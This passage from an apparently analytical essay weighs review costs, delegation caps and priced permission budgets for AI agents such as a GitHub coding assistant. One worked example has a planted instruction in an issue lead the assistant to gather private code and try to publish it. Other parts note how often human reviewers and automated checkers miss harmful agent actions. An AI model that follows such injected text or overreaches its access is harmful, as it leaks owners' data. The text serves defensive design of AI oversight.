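q < 1 − r − c/L

Substituting q = 1 − p and r = p(1 − d) gives the test above without false blocks. The paper concludes that using one confidence threshold for every entry is generally a mistake, because some errors are much worse than others. The same objection applies to an agent that asks for approval whenever it is less than, say, 95% sure.

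A permission checker changes the calculation because it costs so little. Suppose it costs one cent per call and performs as Anthropic measured, catching 83% of harmful calls and blocking 0.4% of harmless ones. If each false block wastes $1, automatic review is worth its cost when a harmful call would lose more than about $17.

Adding a person after the checker is harder to justify. The checker removes most of the harmful calls, so p falls to about 0.00017 for the calls it allows. In Anthropic's study, people blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker let through, or about 5%. With those figures, a second review by a person is worth its cost only when a harmful call would cost more than about $59,000.

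### Loss and reversibility

A review might cost ten cents or five dollars, and a reviewer might catch 5% or 90% of harmful actions. The loss from a single action varies far more, from a minute's annoyance to the destruction of a company's only customer database. Whether a review is worthwhile therefore usually depends on the size of the possible loss. The probability of harm also matters, and it rises when an agent reads text from strangers. But people can seldom estimate how likely a rare failure is, even when they know what losing a particular database would cost, as they often do.

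The relevant loss is what remains after any repair. Suppose a harmful action would cost H if nobody reversed it, that someone notices and reverses it with probability u, and that doing so costs k. Then

L = u × k + (1 − u) × H

A bad change to the main branch might cost $20,000 if it stayed there and $50 to reverse. If the team catches 95% of such changes in time, L is about $1,050, well below the $2,900 threshold. If the same change goes straight to customers' machines and nobody can recall it, L is the full $20,000, and even a tired reviewer who catches 5% of such changes is worth paying for. Being able to undo a change also helps only if someone notices the damage while the change can still be reversed. A recovery folder would not save Mina's files if she looked after the storage service had emptied it.

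*Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly recommends stricter control of irreversible actions, such as emailing an outsider, than of reversible ones, such as drafting the email. It also considers how easily someone can verify the result. An agent can have more freedom when a program can check the outcome, because checking takes little effort and errors come to light early. For some critical tasks, close monitoring may cost more than having a person do the work.

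Errors can also spread when later actions build on an earlier mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a model of how many actions to leave unreviewed. Without spreading, the model gives an all-or-nothing answer, which is to review everything if the expected harm per action, h, exceeds the review cost, c, and otherwise nothing. If errors spread with strength s and h is below c, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

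a = (c − h) / (2sh)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With s = 1.5, an agent whose expected harm is 30% of the review cost should take about 78% of its actions without review. At 80% of the review cost, the share falls to about 8%. The model leaves out reviewers' mistakes, though, so it would recommend too much review for people who miss most harmful actions.

*READY or Not* (2026) shows how much such plans depend on the detection rate. It sets a reliability target for a company's agents and works out which cases must go to a person to meet it. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 policies it examined then sent every case to a person. Even 80% is higher than the rate people achieved in the studies of permission prompts.

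*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that an organisation slip known-bad requests into the approval queue to measure how many its own reviewers catch. It also suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

### Holmström's delegation problem

When an action varies in amount, a limit can partly replace a review. Suppose the GitHub assistant can rent extra servers to run tests, for up to $100. It has seen the code and knows how much testing the repair needs, but it also tends to run more tests than the user would pay for. The user could approve every purchase, but might do better to set a limit and let the assistant choose within it.

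Economists call this the delegation problem. Bengt Holmström analysed it in 1977 and returned to it in a later paper, *On The Theory of Delegation*. In its simplest version, the right amount θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 (here, $0 to $100), and only the agent knows θ. If the agent chooses the amount a, the principal loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent prefers θ + β, where β is its upward bias. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave differently, but can commit in advance to a set of permitted amounts.

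For a bias of up to one half, the best rule is complete freedom up to a cap of 1 − β. The best cap, k, follows in four steps:

1. The agent chooses θ + β if the cap allows it, and otherwise chooses k.
2. Moving the cap slightly therefore matters only when θ lies between k − β and 1.
3. Throughout that range the agent chooses the same amount, k. The single amount with the smallest average squared error is the average of θ over the range, which is (k − β + 1)/2.
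4. Setting k = (k − β + 1)/2 gives k = 1 − β.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the intuition for why a cap beats every other rule. Whenever the agent gets at least as much as it wants, the principal loses at least β². The principal can do better only by giving the agent less than it wants when θ is high, and a single cap is the best way to do that.

If the assistant's bias β is 0.2, the user should let it spend freely up to $80. The average loss is then β² − (4/3)β³, or about 0.029. It would be 0.040 without a cap, and 0.083 if the user ignored the assistant's knowledge and always paid for $50 of testing. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the user's best option is to fix the amount at $50.

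Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the result to AI agents and suggest that the cap could represent a limit on spending, tool use or authorisation. They also consider a principal who is unsure how biased the agent is. If the possible biases have mean m and standard deviation σ, and none of them is larger than the resulting cap, the best cap is

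1 − √(m² + σ²)

If the agent's bias has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the limit falls from $80 to $75. A poorly understood agent should therefore have less freedom than a familiar one with the same average bias. Asking the agent how biased it is would not help, because no set of limits that depends on its answer does better than this single limit.

The result relies on strong assumptions. The agent has to know the right amount exactly, but a real assistant may misjudge how much testing a repair needs. The bias has to be the same size in every case, but a prompt injection can change what an agent pursues halfway through a task. The result also depends on how θ is distributed. In *Random Cap*, Jia (2026) considers an agent with a bias of 0.1 when the right amount is either 0.4 or 0.9. If only those two amounts are permitted, the agent chooses the right one each time, which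 no cap can achieve. Many of the assistant's most dangerous actions, such as deleting a repository, are all-or-nothing, so they have no amount to limit.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating to a capable agent with somewhat different values can have a higher expected value than delegating to a perfectly aligned but less capable one.

Several decisions can also share one limit. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) analyses an agent that makes two independent decisions and is equally biased upward in both. With a bias of two thirds, separate limits would leave the agent no freedom, but the principal can fix the total and let the agent divide it. If the assistant is paying for tests on two repairs from a fixed sum, spending more on one leaves less for the other, so its division of the money reflects what it knows about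 them. This is an argument for giving an agent a budget for the session instead of a separate limit on each purchase.

### Putting a price on authority

A budget can also cover access. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed this for classified documents. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the group wanted rules based on the risk of each transaction instead of the document's classification level. Showing a document once on a secure screen ("soft access") carries less risk than handing over a paper copy ("hard access").

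As Parkinson and colleagues recount, JASON's unit was a token equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and employees could receive new ones every year. Some later designs let employees buy tokens from one another, while others charged for each use of a permission and flagged for audit anyone who ran out. Their designers worried that people would face another decision with every access, and that employees would use up spare tokens before they expired.

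Parkinson and colleagues argue that these problems matter less for software, which can compare prices at every step without getting tired. They illustrate their five-part proposal, elastic least privilege, with a coding assistant whose owner has 48 private repositories and works on two public ones.

| Part | Function | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Authority the agent always holds, free of charge | Reading issues in the two public repositories |
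| Envelope | The most it can obtain unless the owner changes the policy | Reading and writing code in all 50 repositories, and opening pull requests |
| Ceiling | What it can't obtain at any price | Deletions, administrative changes and one dangerous combination of access |
| Lease | How long extra authority lasts | Up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing |
| Budget | What it can spend on extra authority | Up to 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute |

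The dangerous combination has three properties: the session has received untrusted input, it has had access to sensitive data, and it has a channel that can send information out or change something outside. An attacker who wants to steal private code through a prompt injection generally needs all three. If a session has n of them, the price of all its extra authority is multiplied by

1 / (1 − n/3)

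With one property the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With three, the formula would divide by zero, but the program that issues credentials refuses the request before applying the formula. A property stays with the session after the agent gives up the access that introduced it, because the private code or the stranger's text is still in the agent's context.

Suppose the user asks this assistant to fix a failing build in a public repository. The assistant can read public issues, so it already has untrusted input and a multiplier of 1.5. The base rate is 1 unit a minute for reading and 3 for writing, so the rate for read access to the code is 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds an outward channel and raises the multiplier to 3. The rate for reading and writing together is then (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

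The assistant reads the code for six minutes, finds the fault and requests write access. A small surcharge for repeated requests brings the price to 14 units a minute. It pushes the repair six minutes later and gives up both permissions, having spent

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

If the assistant had taken both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240 units and been able to write for more than three times as long.

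In a second case, an issue contains a planted instruction to collect the owner's private code and publish it. The assistant requests access to one private repository a minute and obtains eight before the budget can't cover a ninth. The owner receives a single request for 22 more, which looks odd when the assistant is supposed to be summarizing an issue. When the assistant tries to open a pull request in a public repository, the issuing program refuses, because the session would then have all three properties. It refuses again after the budget has run out and the assistant has lost access to the private code. The ceiling prevents the theft, while the budget only limits how much private code the assistant can read and for how long.

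These figures come from a short simulation with values that Parkinson and colleagues chose to show how the design behaves. No experiments have tested the proposal, and nobody has shown that an agent would plan its work to save units. The closest evidence comes from the tests in which each tool carried a privilege label, and it is weak because labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The issuing program would still enforce the ceiling and the budget even if the agent ignored every price.

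The design has other weaknesses, several of which Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge. A manipulated agent can drain the budget and hold up legitimate work. A high price can reveal which repositories are sensitive. If someone wrongly labels a tool as having no outward channel, the agent could combine all three properties without being refused. Legitimate tasks, such as moving a private project into a public repository, can also hit the ceiling and then need an exception from the owner. The rule also does not cover harm that needs only two of the properties. For example, a planted instruction could lead an agent with write access to damage public code, even when no sensitive data is involved.

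### Three ways to run the GitHub assistant

The case for mostly broad authority is that too many approvals would reduce the benefit of delegating. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that routine work should proceed without review as long as it stays within limits declared in advance. People would step in for high-stakes or irreversible actions, or when an agent needs to know which of several aims matters most. The GitHub assistant would then get a token for one repository and could edit, test and merge without asking. That works well if the project has good tests and the team can reverse a bad merge, but badly if every merge goes straight to customers.

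Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding authority at each tool call, because the exact operation, its target and the text that prompted it aren't available until then. An edit to the deployment settings might be fine if the user asked for it but alarming if the idea came from an issue filed by a stranger, and a token issued that morning can't reflect the difference. Deciding at each call doesn't require a person to approve each one, since software could cheaply check every call against the task.

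Layered designs use different grains for different actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate. The first stage always blocks certain actions, the second allows low-risk ones, and the third sends the rest to a person. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and refers actions to a person if they are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect.

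For the assistant, the layers might look like this:

| Action | Can the team undo it? | Grain |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository's issues and code | Nothing to undo | Session scope |
| Edit code on a separate branch | Yes | Session scope, with an automatic checker |
| Delete the merged branch `fix-build` | Usually | Ticket that software approves if the branch hasn't changed |
| Merge a repair into the main branch | Yes, if someone notices | Ticket that a maintainer approves |
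| Publish a release to customers | Not fully | Ticket that a maintainer approves |
| Delete the repository | Perhaps not | Outside the ceiling |
| Publish code from a private repository | No | Outside the ceiling |

The merge needs a person even though the team can reverse it, because faulty repairs are much more common than one in a thousand.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) adds a way to adjust an agent's authority beneath a fixed ceiling set by the principal. How much authority the agent has depends on whether there is still good evidence for trusting it under present conditions. In Shajari's example, a trading agent places an order in a queue, and a market disruption then invalidates the tests that had justified its trading limit. The system lowers the limit and changes a version number attached to the agent's authority. When the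 order reaches the front of the queue, the system refuses it because it carries the old number. A team could similarly restrict the assistant to read access when its model changes, until the new model passes the team's tests. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker.

A rough calculation shows where the savings come from. Assume a repair takes 100 actions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Harm from 98 of them would cost $50 each, and harm from the other two, changing the deployment settings and publishing a release, would cost $20,000 each. Each review with an ordinary prompt costs $0.50. A person who reviews all 100 actions catches 11% of the harmful ones, the average of Anthropic's early and late rates, while a person who reviews only two catches 17% of the harmful actions they review. The last row uses the most effective prompt from Hossain and colleagues'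 study, which took twice as long to read and led people to catch 76%.

| Design | Reviews by a person | Cost of reviews | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad authority | 0 | $0 | $45 | $45 |
| A person approves every action | 100 | $50 | $40 | $90 |
| Layered, ordinary prompts | 2 | $1 | $38 | $39 |
| Layered, detailed prompts | 2 | $2 | $15 | $17 |

With these numbers, approving everything costs twice as much as approving nothing. Cutting reviews to two saves little by itself compared with broad authority. Using some of the time saved to improve the prompt for the actions that matter saves more. The 76% detection rate is probably too high for ordinary work, where harmful requests are much rarer than in that study. At 30% detection, the last row would total about $35.

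The calculation also assumes that under all four designs the assistant can do only the 100 things its task involves. A token covering every repository the user can reach would add losses unrelated to the repair. A ceiling prevents many of those losses without requiring anyone's attention during the task, so it is worth having even for a team that prefers broad authority beneath it.

Layers depend on someone sorting the actions correctly. Categories that are too coarse block safe actions, and ones that are too fine take too much work to maintain. Shell commands are especially hard to sort. Running the tests can execute any code in the project, even though it sounds harmless, so the possible loss includes everything that the credentials on that machine allow. A team could ask a maintainer to approve every test run, or it could move the release credential to another machine and run the tests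 in a sandbox without internet access. The second option might reduce the possible loss from $20,000 to the price of a new sandbox, and the test runs would no longer need a person's approval.
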